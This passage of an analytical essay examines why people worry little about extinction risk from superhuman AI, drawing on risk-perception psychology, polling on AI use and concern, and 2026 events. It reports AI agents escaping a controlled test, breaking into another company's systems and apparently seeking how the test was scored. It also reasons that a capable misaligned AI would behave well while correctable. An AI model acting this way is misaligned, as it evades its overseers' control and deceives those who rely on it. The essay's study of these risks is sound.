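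Wulff and colleagues pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between choices from experience and choices from description was 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It rose to about 20 points when one option was a sure thing, and on one of the two measures it almost vanished when both options were risky. Sampling error was the largest cause. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome about a third of the time. But sampling error was not the only cause. When the team looked only at people whose samples closely matched the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems they could check.

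The evidence for recency was weaker. Recent outcomes had extra influence only when people chose when to stop sampling, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. The updating formula predicts the effect in both situations, so it cannot fully explain the results. People may stop right after seeing an outcome that convinces them, which would make the last few draws look influential even if they remembered the earlier ones just as well.

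The gap is real, but it is well below the 36 points of the original experiment, and much of it disappears when people see a fair sample. None of these experiments measured fear. Weber infers from people's choices that they felt less at risk, which is reasonable when they might lose 64 cents but much less certain when the risk is the end of the world.

### What calm years can show

The experiments also seem to predict the opposite of dismissal in the case of AI. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people learn about the risk from descriptions, and descriptions led the students to give rare events too much weight. On that basis, we would expect someone who reads that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone to worry too much.

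Weber offers a partial answer. People sometimes ignore small risks they have read about, as when they fail to buy subsidised flood insurance. She suggests that people may exaggerate or ignore a described risk depending on how much dread it inspires, but she presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

People outside the laboratory learn about risk from both description and experience. Marta has read the warnings, but she has also lived through several decades in which no machine harmed anyone she knows. Each participant in these experiments mostly relied on one source or the other, so the results do not show which has more influence when the two conflict. If experience does, those decades could explain why the warnings affect her so little.

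Those years give her less evidence of safety than they seem to. If a disaster has an independent 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 30 years without it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 30 years without the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

Thirty years without a disaster are therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but hardly any evidence against a yearly risk of 1%. A 1% yearly risk still adds up to a 26% chance over 30 years, which is higher than Marta's estimate for AI.

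The 26% who experience a flood can warn everyone else, but human extinction would leave no survivors to give a warning. Everyone alive has seen it zero times, whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 10%, so a person whose worry depended entirely on her own experience would feel equally calm in both cases. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from humanity's survival so far about the risks it has faced, since nobody would be there to consider the question if humanity had not survived.

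The difficulty is more basic for superhuman AI, because people have never lived with it. Humans have always lived with asteroids, so their survival at least took place while asteroids were around. Marta's quiet decades passed without superhuman AI, so they give no reason to expect it to be either dangerous or safe.

Lack of experience can't fully explain people's calm, however. Nobody has lived through a nuclear war between great powers, yet most of the Americans YouGov asked picked it as a likely cause of human extinction. Some AI researchers are also badly frightened, although they have no more experience of AI catastrophe than anyone else. Weber thinks climate scientists worry more than the public partly because some have watched the Arctic change, but also because their training leads them to rely more on analysis. Only the second reason could apply to AI researchers.

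### Dread, the unknown and nuclear power

Research on which hazards people fear makes the calm about AI seem even stranger. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and whether those exposed could control them. Weber reproduces Slovic's 1987 map of 81 hazards, which reduces 15 characteristics to two dimensions. Hazards that are catastrophic and hard to control, such as reactor accidents and nerve gas, score high on "dread risk". Those that are new, poorly understood and difficult to detect, such as radiation and DNA technology, score high on "unknown risk".

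People tend to see much more danger in hazards like these than technical experts do, and nuclear power is the standard example. Weber uses the same map to explain why climate change causes so little alarm. People who think of it as a gradual rise in temperature find it familiar and manageable, if necessary by moving from Miami to Vancouver.

That explanation does not carry over to superhuman AI, which seems to belong in the most frightening corner of Slovic's map, though the map does not include it. It would be new, and nobody fully understands how it would work. Its aims might be impossible to detect from outside, and if the argument for the risk is right, it could kill everyone with no way to stop it. By that measure, people ought to fear it at least as much as they fear a nuclear power station.

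People may fear superhuman AI less because it doesn't exist. Slovic's respondents rated existing technologies and activities, such as living within 20 miles of a reactor, and may have felt dread because they had no doubt that these were real. If disbelief prevents dread, people who expect an AI catastrophe should be very alarmed. In The Argument's poll, such people were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the poll did not measure dread.

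Believing that someone could always turn AI off would make it seem less dreadful, but confidence in human control does not seem common enough to explain the general lack of alarm. Most Americans in YouGov's October 2025 poll expected AI to become too advanced for humans to control, and the conclusion seems to hold even if agreement bias inflated that result.

The images people connect with a hazard look like a better explanation. People were afraid of reactors before they had seen a major reactor disaster, most likely because the word "nuclear" made them think of the bomb. The research Weber cites on the disagreement between experts and the public dates from 1978, before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Weber also cites a 1996 study by Peters and Slovic, who asked people what came to mind when they heard "nuclear power". How pleasant or unpleasant those associations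 were helped predict how risky people considered the technology.

This weakens Weber's emphasis on personal experience, because most people who feared reactors had never experienced a meltdown or a nuclear attack. Apparently, real events that had happened to others were enough to frighten them. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the grim images that people associate with it come mostly from films. Researchers could test this with Peters and Slovic's method, by asking people what "superhuman AI" brings to mind and checking whether those who think of something real and unpleasant are more afraid.

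Some of the puzzle may come from comparing different measures. Slovic's respondents reacted to hazards on a list researchers gave them. When pollsters ask people about the danger of AI in a similar way, many also express concern, as most of Quinnipiac's respondents did. AI looks neglected mainly when people have to rank it against health care and the cost of living, and nuclear power might too. A fair comparison would give the public and AI researchers the same list, with both superhuman AI and nuclear power on it.

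Everyday exposure also makes a hazard seem less risky, according to Weber, who uses this to explain why nuclear engineers are calmer than the public. With AI, the public has everyday exposure too. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may come to think of superhuman AI as a better version of something familiar, and so not new or mysterious enough to be frightening.

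## What contact with AI teaches people about the threat

Everyday contact with AI is less common and more limited than people who work with it might assume. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 US adults that February. About half (49%) used chatbots, and 24% used one daily, mostly to look things up or get work done. More people (60%) read the AI summaries that appear above search results. These summaries may be the main thing many Americans have seen AI do.

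Pew also asked what technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. According to Gottfried and colleagues, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. In 2007, Yudkowsky estimated the share for such stories at more than half. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but many people now seem to picture AI as a product they have used.

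That product may give them an outdated idea of what AI can do. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the public still rated AI as worse than people at every task listed, including driving and giving medical or financial advice. People who use a free or older model might well rate AI lower than people who use the strongest models, and so underestimate future systems too. This is plausible but hard to check with existing surveys, because Pew asked which brands people use, and a brand like ChatGPT covers models of very different strength. A researcher could test this by giving half of a sample a weak model for a month and the other half a strong one, then asking everyone what AI can do.

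### What a helpful chatbot shows

Suppose Marta, the nurse from the earlier examples, has used a chatbot ten times a day for three years to draft letters and look up drug names, and it has never done anything sinister. She can reasonably conclude that it is useful and that training can produce a system that mostly does what people ask. If training regularly produced hostile chatbots, she would have noticed. Her experience is therefore some evidence against the claim that developers cannot give AI the aims they intend.

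People learn little about a chatbot's rare behaviour from using it. If a chatbot did something seriously wrong in one conversation in a million, someone who had had about 11,000 conversations with it would have about a 1% chance of having seen it happen, while a company that handles a billion conversations could expect about a thousand cases.

Someone whose chatbot has drafted good letters for three years has learned little about much more capable systems. A system with the wrong aims that could plan well would have a reason to behave while people could still correct it, so it would draft letters just as politely as a trustworthy one. A weaker system with the wrong aims would probably give itself away, so the good letters are better evidence about present chatbots than about superhuman AI.

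### What mistakes show

Chatbots make obvious mistakes, such as inventing a source or getting a sum wrong, but these mistakes are a poor guide to how far off a much more capable system is. A user who sees them may think that nothing so clumsy could take over the world, and she may be right about the model she is using. If a model got each step of a plan right 95% of the time and never noticed its own errors, it would complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. Someone who asks a few questions a week might barely notice this improvement, since she would go from seeing one error in 20 answers to one in 200.

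Chatbots still sometimes invent sources, though their developers don't want them to, which suggests that developers cannot fully control what training produces. This can be a mild reason to worry, but making up a source is very different from pursuing a harmful aim, so it is only weak evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

People do not seem to draw broad conclusions from AI's mistakes. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that alerts people to risks while they use a chatbot. Participants came to see the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct, yet their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. Afterwards, 27 of the 45 said they were more cautious about chatbot answers, checked them more or trusted them less, even when the tool was off. The study was small, and it measured trust in answers, not fear of what AI might do. In a survey, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative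 AI Risks* (2026), participants named a wide range of risks when asked about particular uses of AI, so people can see that it goes wrong.

### Do people who use AI more worry less?

In most surveys, people who use AI more are less likely to see it as a threat. In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether AI was just another technological advance or a novel threat. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% called it just another advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it.

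The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. "Heavy" users had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, and "light" users a few times at most. The table shows the share who expected AI's impact over the next ten years to be negative.

| Expected a negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
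|---|---|---|---|
| The US overall (February–March) | 46% | 47% | 34% |
| The US overall (June–July) | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills (June–July) | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Jobs (June–July) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security (June–July) | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were the least negative about AI's overall impact in both surveys, though in the earlier one non-users were no more negative than light users. Heavy users were no less negative than others about jobs and privacy. They seem to think better of what AI does for them without being any less worried about some of the harm it might do to society.

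None of these questions is about extinction. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes somewhat closer, although it asked about AI systems with subjective experience. Members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to agree that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Among AI researchers, use made no significant difference. Working in the technology industry does not seem to reassure people much either. In an early 2026 YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the industry were concerned that a technology might end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

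These correlations don't show that using AI calms people, because worried people may avoid it. Pew's non-users cited lack of interest most often, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Across age groups, more use goes with more worry. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

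### An experiment with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a randomised experiment, run in July 2023, on whether using ChatGPT changes people's minds. The researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts, though only 30% used it every week. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

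Afterwards, those in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity and that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial. They had not become more optimistic about everything, since they were no less afraid for their own jobs and were more in favour of government retraining programmes.

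This study is the best evidence that contact with AI makes the danger seem less serious. The effect is hard to justify, because learning that ChatGPT can tidy up an email gives someone almost no information about whether a far more capable system would threaten humanity. Participants who had just used ChatGPT may have taken "AI" to mean ChatGPT, and so not have changed their minds about superhuman AI. They also gave their opinions in the same session, which typically took 28 minutes, so the effect may have worn off by the following week. And they used a 2023 model, which was much weaker than those of 2026.

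### Watching opinions over time

Concern about AI has not fallen with wider use, as it might have if using AI reassured people. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed almost flat and was 52% again in June 2026. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44% between 2023 and 2026, although Pew changed that question in 2026. Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, about where it had been in 2023.

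These trends don't contradict the experiment. Suppose starting to use ChatGPT makes a person 10 percentage points less likely to be concerned. A 26-point rise in use would then lower the national share of concerned people by only 2.6 points (0.26 × 10), and a little bad news could cancel that out.

Following the same people over time is more informative, and Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both surveys, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3), which is no clear change. Yet the same people's opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points. Their views could evidently shift within a few months, and they shifted most on something that might be built nearby. Annenberg did not report separate results for people who had begun to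 use AI more, so its figures cannot show how using AI more affects a person's views.

Gallup has followed workers for longer, but it asks about jobs. Makridis (2026) reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent AI users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think technology would very likely eliminate their job within five years. Among the same workers over time, the link between frequent use and this fear was weaker when they felt respected at work. This supports his claim about managers better than the claim that use causes fear, because people whose jobs AI can do may both use it more and have more reason to worry.

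Other surveys found the opposite. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that American workers who don't use AI were 18 points more likely than those who do to see it as a threat to their own careers. In the UK, 48% of non-users and 21% of users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. The wording of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. A translator who uses AI every day might call it an opportunity and still expect her current job to disappear.

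Overall, contact with AI probably reassures people a little about AI in general, at least briefly. The effect seems too small to explain why so many people who say extinction is likely do not treat it as a priority.

### Near misses

People also hear about AI from the news, including reports of AI systems that did things nobody had authorised but caused no catastrophe. Research on hurricanes gives some idea of how people react to such near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied cases in which only good luck had prevented the harm.

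In the first study, participants decided whether to buy flood insurance, and those who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. Near-miss information again made people less cautious. This is a clearer mistake than the first, because someone who already knows the odds learns nothing from having been lucky last time. According to Newswise, risk professionals reacted the same way as the general public.

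A near miss can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined several situations, including a household in the path of a hurricane and a planned Caribbean cruise. People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. People seem more likely to take the second view when something reminds them of damage, for example when a storm spared their house but hurt someone else.

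An invented example shows why the difference matters. A homeowner thinks it equally likely that her house stands on a safe site or an exposed one. Each storm has these possible results:

| What the water does | Safe site | Exposed site |
|---|---|---|
| Floods the house | 10% | 50% |
| Stops just short of the door | 2% | 20% |
| Stays well away | 88% | 30% |

Suppose a homeowner doesn't know whether her site is safe or exposed, and puts the chance that a coming storm will flood her house at 30%. If she later learns only that the house stayed dry, she should lower her estimate for the next storm to 24%, because dry houses are more common on safe sites. But if she learns that the water stopped just short of the door, she should raise it to 46%, because this happens ten times as often on exposed sites. Her house is undamaged in both cases, but her estimate should depend on how close the water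 came.

Near misses from real storms may affect people's decisions less than these experiments suggest. Dillon-Merrill, one of the near-miss researchers, describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's 1998 study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents evacuated for the first, Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor part in residents' decisions about whether to leave.

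### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored. In June, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal.

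A newspaper reader could reasonably infer that AI agents sometimes pursue a task by means that nobody approved, and that a leading developer could not reliably contain them. Both points support parts of the argument for existential risk. The reader could not infer that the agents wanted power, that they would have resisted being switched off, or that more capable systems will do worse. The reader also could not tell how often such incidents happen. Customers mostly see the models that companies consider fit to sell, while newspapers mostly report the tests that go wrong, so the two samples are skewed in opposite directions.

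It is also unclear what kind of near miss this was. Nothing suggests that these agents came close to killing anyone, so "we were safe" is a fair judgement about extinction in July 2026. For a damaging cyberattack, "we were nearly hit" may be closer to the truth. A reader could feel reassured that people found and stopped the agents, or alarmed that hundreds of them got out without OpenAI knowing. To judge the risk from later systems, it is more useful to ask how close the developer came to losing control altogether.

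### What changed afterwards

Opinion about AI in general barely moved. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% of respondents to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC said it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two pollsters worded their questions differently, but a large shift would probably have shown up. Answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question about harm in daily life also changed little.

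A Reuters/Ipsos poll did find a rise in negative views of AI. Of 1,277 US adults polled up to 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since March (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on that difference is roughly four points, so the rise may be due to chance. The August poll also came after OpenAI's agents had been in the news, so it doesn't measure opinion before the breach.

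In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Some 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. These figures are high, but nobody can tell whether the breach raised them without answers to the same questions from before July.

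The official response was modest at first. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company. The Straits Times reports that calls for federal action had produced little by 20 September. President Trump favoured fast development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

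### Would a warning shot make the risk feel real?

Some people expect the public to become alarmed after a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to show the danger but small enough for humanity to survive and learn from. There is some precedent for this. The United States changed its security policies after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and its emergency management after Hurricane Katrina. But both disasters killed well over a thousand people, so they provide little evidence about what follows an incident in which nobody dies.

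The events of 2026 are evidence against a simple version of the claim, that any sufficiently striking incident makes people take the threat seriously. Hundreds of AI agents attacked a company against their developer's wishes, which is close to what people who warn about AI had been describing, yet the available polls show no clear jump in concern. But most of the poll questions were about AI in general. Some people may have become more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their answer about whether it is developing too fast. The polls could also have missed a change in priorities. A much better test would be to repeat the questions The Argument asked just before the incidents, about extinction and people's top two issues.

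A warning shot might need victims whom people can identify with. Trippenbach and colleagues noted that searches for "AI regulation" rose only after press reports of suicides linked to AI. The Hugging Face breach had no such victims. But an incident with such victims may lead people to worry about that particular harm. Parents who read about a teenager's suicide may want safer chatbots for children, but the story gives them no reason to conclude that superhuman AI could end humanity.

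Even people who become alarmed could stop after one precaution, as Weber's farmers tended to, and fix only the fault that caused the incident. After an AI agent escapes a test, the company can secure the test and a government can require companies to report escapes. Both steps would be sensible, but either could leave people feeling that they had dealt with the problem, even if the next system would be harder to contain.

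People who hope for a warning shot also assume that one would come. Weaker systems may provide one, because they misjudge what they can get away with. A system that plans better than people do would have a reason to avoid any attempt it expected to fail, so it might give no visible warning. Sceptics can fairly object that this makes the theory hard to test, since its supporters would count both incidents and quiet years as consistent with danger. Supporters can answer this objection only by saying in advance what they expect weaker systems to do and what result would make them less worried.

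## Other people's calm and reasons not to believe

People decide how alarming an event is partly by watching how others react. Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this by sending smoke through a wall vent into a waiting room where male university students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who noticed the smoke, shrugged and kept writing, and the rest sat in groups of three real participants. The researchers watched for six minutes, or until somebody left to report the smoke.

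| Who was in the room | Sample | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 students | 75% |
| One student with two calm actors | 10 students | 10% |
| Three students | 8 groups | 38% |

If the students in groups of three had acted independently, each as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight groups. The samples were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

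The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is unsure what the smoke means and tries to look calm while he checks the others' faces. The others do the same, so everyone sees calm people and concludes that nothing is wrong. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have made up these explanations to excuse themselves. But if they were sincere, the others' calm had changed their beliefs as well as their behaviour.

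According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a summary from a project on reproducible research, people in groups also fail to act because each person leaves it to someone else. That could explain why nobody reported the smoke, but it is a poor explanation of why students would stay in a room they thought was on fire.

It can be reasonable to take calm as a sign of safety. Suppose a student thinks the smoke is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that each of his two companions would stay calm 95% of the time if it were harmless. If each would stay calm only 25% of the time in danger, as the students who were alone did, their calm should lower his estimate of the danger from 50% to about 6%. But if they take their cue from other people and would stay calm 90% of the time even in danger, his estimate should fall only to about 47%. Marta's colleagues at the hospital never mention AI.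 Their silence should reassure her a good deal if each of them has looked into the danger and rejected it, but hardly at all if they are quiet because everyone else is.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He noted that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people leave when the alarm rings and hesitate when they see smoke. He inferred that people who hesitate are mainly afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge: everyone knows about the fire, and everyone knows that everyone else knows.

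Yudkowsky argued that no advance in AI will be an undeniable sign of danger, because experts will always be able to explain it away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Even inventors can fail to see their own success coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for an undeniable sign will wait until it is too late to do much.

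The students said they had thought the smoke was harmless, whereas Yudkowsky thinks people suspect the danger and are embarrassed to act. Embarrassment could explain why someone who privately puts the risk at 20% never mentions it at work. It is a worse explanation of why so many people tell an anonymous online poll that extinction is unlikely, since nobody is watching. One reader commented under the essay that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood. If so, their obedience is weak evidence that embarrassment holds them back when there is no alarm.

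Grace (2021) agrees with about half of the essay but rejects its account of fire alarms. She points out that people took precautions over the ozone hole, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons without a single moment when worry became acceptable. Evidence and respected people can gradually make a worry respectable. A commenter on her essay, *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck*, accepts that such alarms are rare but argues that this is bad news, because without them people have no way to create common knowledge.

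Events since 2017 mostly support Grace on this point. Voicing worry about AI has become much more respectable, and no single event caused the change. But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep arguing about the signs, as they did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Where the analogy holds

The presence of other people seems to matter most when a danger is unclear. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who sat with someone posing as another participant. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

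*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled decades of such research, and later papers describe its result in different ways. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* says that the effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* says only that the effect was weaker when people perceived danger. The second description is safer, but either one seems to strengthen the analogy with AI, because the danger from AI is highly ambiguous. However, these studies are mostly about helping a stranger, whereas the students in the smoke had their own safety to consider.

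The analogy is also weaker because nobody spoke up in most of the smoky rooms, whereas people have been warning about AI for years. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, participants often gave an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room did, but they made about a quarter as many errors when one other person answered correctly. If people responded to warnings about AI in the same way, one credible person saying "this is dangerous" should free many others to agree.

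Researchers could also check directly whether people misjudge each other's worry. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber did this for climate change in 2022 and found that Americans guessed about 40% of the public supported major climate policies, when 66% to 80% did. A pollster could ask people both how worried they are about superhuman AI and how worried they think others are. If there is pluralistic ignorance about the risk, people should underestimate how worried others are.

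### A warning from inside

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before about 2030. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) describes his post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry.

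His former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. He said there was a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Both men said current models could not cause extinction.

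Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon's post was viewed more than 125 million times. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making AI models more capable, but a user quoted in The Indian Express' *'Gambling with our lives'* complained that he had won everyone's attention and then offered "zero solutions". Hubinger kept his job, and both companies went on developing more powerful AI.

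### Judging the warning by the warner

Few listeners can check whether 10% is a sensible estimate, but they can see how the person giving it behaves. Wennerberg thought Hubinger sounded as if he were sharing a fun fact. He had the opposite complaint about Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who estimated a roughly 20% chance that misaligned AI would kill people, enslave them or otherwise end normal life within a year. Wennerberg thought Shlegeris had buried this warning in a long post full of dry qualifications. He says he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed such things.

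He contrasts these researchers with the protest group Stop AI, some of whose members chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. He thinks nobody could doubt their sincerity, but that they also seem to have been driven a little mad. So a listener who wants to dismiss the warning can take calm as a sign of insincerity or panic as a sign of instability.

Calm is weaker evidence of insincerity than Wennerberg suggests. When a surgeon calmly tells a patient that an operation carries a 10% risk of death, the patient does not conclude that the surgeon made up the risk. People who discuss a danger every day get used to it, and a researcher can be as unmoved by his own estimate as Marta is by hers.

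But unlike a surgeon, who did not cause the illness, Hubinger works for a company that is building the thing he fears. Coxon said the reasoning he met at Anthropic was that someone will build superintelligence anyway, nobody else will do it responsibly, and Anthropic must therefore get there first. A person who accepts this could sincerely believe in the 10% and stay to reduce it, but the argument would also appeal to someone who simply wanted to keep a good job. Hubinger's choice to stay is therefore a poor guide to what he believes.

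Coxon's choice to leave is more informative, because he gave up money to do it. Mint reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong.

### The suspicion of marketing

Some critics think warnings about superhuman AI help sell AI. According to Wennerberg, the technology writer Paris Marx calls the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" meant to make the companies' products look powerful and to draw attention away from more ordinary harms.

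The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that both enthusiasts and doomsayers reinforce it. He objects that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they build AI, while ignoring critics with other kinds of expertise. He also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that rules designed around "a future fantasy" will do nothing to limit the power the companies already have.

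Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what a marketing campaign would require. He also told Axios that he had no vested shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, published by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, adds that many of the scientists who warn of the risk gain nothing by it, and that companies said almost nothing about the risk until May 2023.

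PauseAI overstates the companies' silence. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and with no chatbot to sell, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ball himself notes that such warnings go back years, and mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is hard to see how marketing for today's products could have produced these warnings.

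These replies are good answers to the claim that people who warn about AI are lying. They don't answer Ball, who thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. A sincere warning can still make a company look important, and the company may repeat it for that reason. A listener can sensibly trust anyone with a stake in AI less, but she would have to discount the companies' reassurances too. She would still need to consider the argument for the risk, which doesn't depend on who makes it.

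### Reminders of death

PauseAI thinks people accept the marketing theory mainly because it is comforting, since people who hear that everyone might die look for a way not to believe it. The best-known version of this idea is terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people would be terrified if they dwelt on their own deaths, so they protect themselves by holding on to something that will outlast them, such as a religion, a nation or a set of values, and by feeling that they live up to it. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend their view of the world more strongly.

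In a 1989 study, 22 American judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set it at $455 on average, while the others set it at $50. The researchers took this as a sign that thinking about death had made the judges keener to uphold their moral standards.

Trippenbach and colleagues use the theory to explain why people resist messages about extinction. They suggest that a phrase as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, catches people's attention and then triggers their defences, so they dismiss it. But they acknowledge that the same warnings moved people who now work on AI safety to act, and suggest that these people are unusually able to cope with reminders of death. That may be true, but without a separate measure of this ability, the theory fits any response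 to a warning.

The theory's main experimental finding also failed to replicate in Many Labs 4, published in 2022. Richard Klein and his colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some participants wrote about their own death and others about something unrelated. They then read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it, and rated the writers. Under the theory, participants who had written about death should have favoured the patriotic writer more strongly, but they did not. The effect was absent both in laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice and in those that designed their own version. Klein's team concluded that the original result was a false positive, or that the conditions it needs are poorly understood or no longer exist.

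Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the team had broken its own preregistered plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they applied the plan's minimum and looked at the laboratories that had used the original researchers' advice, they found the predicted effect. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues then reanalysed the data in 2023 under many different rules about whom to include, and most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect. The critics were right to hold the team to its plan, but a result that depends so much on which laboratories are included is not a firm basis for explaining how people respond to AI.

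An earlier meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) found a fairly large average effect across 277 experiments. But the early meta-analysis of psychological distance also found a fairly large effect before other researchers corrected it for publication bias.

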